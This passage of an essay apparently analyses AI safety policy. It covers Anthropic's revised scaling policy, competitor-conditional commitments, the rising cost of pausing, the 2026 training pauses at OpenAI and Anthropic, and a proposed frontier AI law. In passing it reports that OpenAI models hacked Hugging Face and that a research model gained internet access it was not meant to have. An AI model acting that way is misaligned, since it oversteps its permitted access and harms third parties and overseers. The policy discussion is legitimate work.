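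Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the higher levels looked impossible for one company to reach alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

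Anthropic's old promise put pressure on its measurements as well as its safeguards. GovAI points out that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could force the company into a very expensive pause, which gave it a reason to conclude that the model had not.

GovAI compares three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the last, and says that the risk reports improved its initially negative view. It still thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. It would have liked less burdensome unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals, and more lobbying for regulation. It also fairly criticizes Anthropic for largely evaluating its own work.

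The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another, though he credits the company for admitting the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

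Karnofsky is right about the wording and Mowshowitz about the impression it gave. The timing matters more than their dispute to anyone deciding how far to rely on such policies. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could sustain and withdrew the promise before it reached levels whose safeguards it thought it could not sustain. The government in Acemoglu and Rafey's climate model has the same problem with its carbon tax.

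Other developers had also made their commitments partly conditional on what competitors did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its use of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

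These clauses are understandable individually but weak together. One careless company can give a second grounds to relax, and a third can then cite both. OpenAI's conditions should slow this down, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

### Why stopping becomes more expensive

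A promise to pause becomes harder for an AI company to keep as it grows from a young company with few customers into one that has signed contracts, sold shares and built products other people rely on for their work.

Delaying a model loses a developer more money if it has signed a computing contract it cannot cancel. Suppose a new model would earn $1.5 billion a month and need computing power costing $1 billion a month. A developer that rents the computers by the month loses $0.5 billion for each month it waits. A developer with a contract it cannot cancel still has to pay for the computers, so it loses the full $1.5 billion, or less if it can use them for safety research or to run older models. The real contracts are very large. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and in November 2025 that Anthropic had committed to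 buy $30 billion.

Selling shares to the public adds owners who may have invested for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Before that, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit and protects those who choose caution, but does not require them to do so.

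The first evidence of how shareholders react to a delay is surprising. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model, and that its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. But the delay was short, Anthropic had released new models earlier that month, and the same announcement contained good commercial news. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in several software companies fell that day after Anthropic said Claude was helping it to replace outside software with its own. We cannot infer from one day's trading how shareholders would respond to a year-long delay.

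Customers' dependence on a model should make AI companies more reluctant to recall it than to postpone the next one. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, is making Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. If Anthropic paused training, KPMG would still have the model it already uses, but withdrawing that model after discovering a danger could interrupt the firm's work.

Governments can become dependent too. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. A government that uses a company's models against its enemies may hesitate to delay the next model. It may also act quickly when it sees a threat to itself. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals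 from its two newest models, citing national security.

### Companies that slowed down anyway

OpenAI has held back valuable work more than once. In August 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and that tighter security caused significant costs and delays.

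OpenAI's framework had some effect when the company found early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach its "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The framework then required stronger safeguards before development could resume, according to an AFP report published by ARY News, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two required safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. The company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in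 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as in aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and may delay it further if security and alignment have not improved enough. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Version 3 of the policy did not obviously require it.

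So companies sometimes resist commercial pressure even without a binding promise. There is also some evidence that the softer parts of the policy work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of its published goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. But Anthropic had chosen the goal itself and had said it was moderately confident of reaching it.

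The pauses are weak evidence of what a developer would do if safeguards needed another year and a rival was about to overtake it. They lasted weeks, the companies decided when to end them, and both went on releasing new models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look careful, because its August pause came after an attack on another company had become public.

### Judging the change against three alternatives

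Whether version 3 left the world worse protected depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic has two careless rivals, each with a 4% yearly chance of causing a disaster. Anthropic's risk is 2% if it keeps going with incomplete safeguards and 1% if it pauses to finish them. Adding risks this small is accurate enough.

| Path | Anthropic | Two rivals | Total |
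|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps going with incomplete safeguards | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| It keeps the old promise, and rivals do not change | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| It keeps the old promise, falls behind, and rivals become more reckless | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| A law makes all three finish their safeguards | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Continuing is slightly worse than keeping the old promise if the rivals do not change, and slightly better if they become more reckless. It is much worse than a law that binds all three. Even if one rival were abroad and beyond the law's reach, the total would be 6%.

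Anthropic's defence depends on the third row, and therefore on its claim that a careful company at the frontier makes others more careful. Some evidence supports this claim. Other companies copied Anthropic's framework, and Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that rivals often adopt a safety practice after losing job candidates to Anthropic because of it. But Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up, and Nolan reports that some safety researchers accuse Anthropic of pushing the industry towards AI that builds its own successors.

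The assumption that rivals would carry on if one company paused looks weaker since August. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would need shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A company risks less by pausing if its closest rival is willing to slow down. Anthropic could not have known in February that OpenAI would be willing, but that willingness is a good reason to restore some of the old promise now. Anthropic should at least commit to a pause of fixed length when its own tests find an unacceptable risk, whatever its rivals are doing, since it would probably not lose its place at the frontier in a few months.

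### What a binding law could do

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier, built on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders test the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
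3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. The authorities can stop a model from advancing if its safeguards do not match its capabilities.

Amodei wants all this to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. He had already called for stronger policy in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A Turkish report on that essay, TRT Haber's *Anthropic Üst Yöneticisi Amodei'den yapay zeka için bağlayıcı düzenleme çağrısı*, describes the essay's model for regulation as the American aviation regulator, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

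An agency's power to block a model would work much like licensing. It would address the externality, because a developer could no longer save money by skipping a safeguard that mainly protects other people. It would also weaken the excuse that a competitor would skip the safeguard anyway. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major companies already test their models, and asks what would make compulsory tests effective. The agency would need its own experts and clear grounds for refusal, or it would end up approving whatever the companies submitted.

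Safety requirements alone also leave room for risk compensation. In Trammell's model, a company that must keep a 90% chance of survival can choose a capability of 0.42 when the amount of safety work is 4. If the regulator has overestimated the safety work and the true amount is 2, the chance of survival is only 81%. A fixed limit on capability would not loosen because of that mistake. Amodei's fifth principle is a compromise that lets capability rise as long as safeguards keep up. This makes it easier for companies to accept but leaves it open to the measurement problems Anthropic had with its own thresholds.

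Outside evaluators working inside an AI company make it harder for the company to hide or play down bad news. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let such evaluators in, but Mowshowitz says that neither has provided the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The law should also let evaluators report directly to the regulator, because a company can ignore findings that are reported only to it.

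The waiting period is meant to keep developers from rushing to use each new model to build the next. It would matter more as AI research became faster. If a cycle of research and training takes 120 days, a 90-day wait lengthens it to 210 days. If automation cuts the cycle to 10 days, the same wait lengthens it tenfold, to 100 days. However fast the research becomes, a developer could complete no more than about four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. People would have that time to study each model before developers used it to build its successor.

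Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would still allow up to 26 cycles a year. During the wait, it will do security and safety research with models it considers safe. The rule would apply only to significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid it by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count all improvements since the last wait, not just those since the last model.

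### Agreements between rivals and between states

Rivals could also agree to slow down, which would address the fear of falling behind more directly. The White House has promoted a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company backing out would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The same concern arises in Polborn's model of competition, where the most reckless developer sets the level of danger for everyone.

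Antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to agree to delay new models. It generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back what they sell, because customers then pay more for less. A joint delay could look like such an agreement, whatever its purpose. The waiver that Amodei requested for certain safety conversations might let companies share evidence of danger, but it might not cover a joint promise to wait. Legislation avoids most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with one another.

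An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by stopping exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres elsewhere. It can then use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. This is consistent with the race models, in which a developer with a large lead can put more effort into safety. The plan works only if the law makes companies use the extra time for safety, because otherwise they may race one another.

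An agreement with China would reduce the need for a lead in AI. In June, Anthropic suggested a way for countries to slow or pause AI development together, loosely modelled on treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading developers would all have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* finds the proposal short on specifics and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down. The US and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent a misunderstanding but doesn't limit AI training.

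### Regulatory capture and the bills in Congress

Some critics suspect that large developers want regulation because it would protect them from competition. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports concerns that tighter rules would give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. These critics are alleging regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

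The charge of regulatory capture is plausible, since large companies can more easily pay for audits and lawyers, and a regulator short of experts may rely on theirs. But parts of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period most hurts whichever company is furthest ahead, because the others can use the time to catch up. The plan also spares most small companies, because it covers only those near the frontier. And a company can have selfish reasons to support a good rule. If it would like to be careful but fears its rivals, it gains from a law that makes everyone careful. The best protection against capture is to keep the companies from writing the standards or choosing their own evaluators.

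Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban is the strictest kind of capability limit and would remove the prize that drives the race, at least within the United States. Congress would have to define superintelligence in terms that inspectors could check before a company built it. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose the benefits.

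Several other bills, including the Hawley-Murphy and Blackburn bills described earlier, deal mainly with who pays for harm. They would give developers more reason to be careful but would not set a pace for development. Amodei has also asked Congress to pass three measures on chip exports, which would slow foreign rivals but not regulate American companies' own safeguards. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
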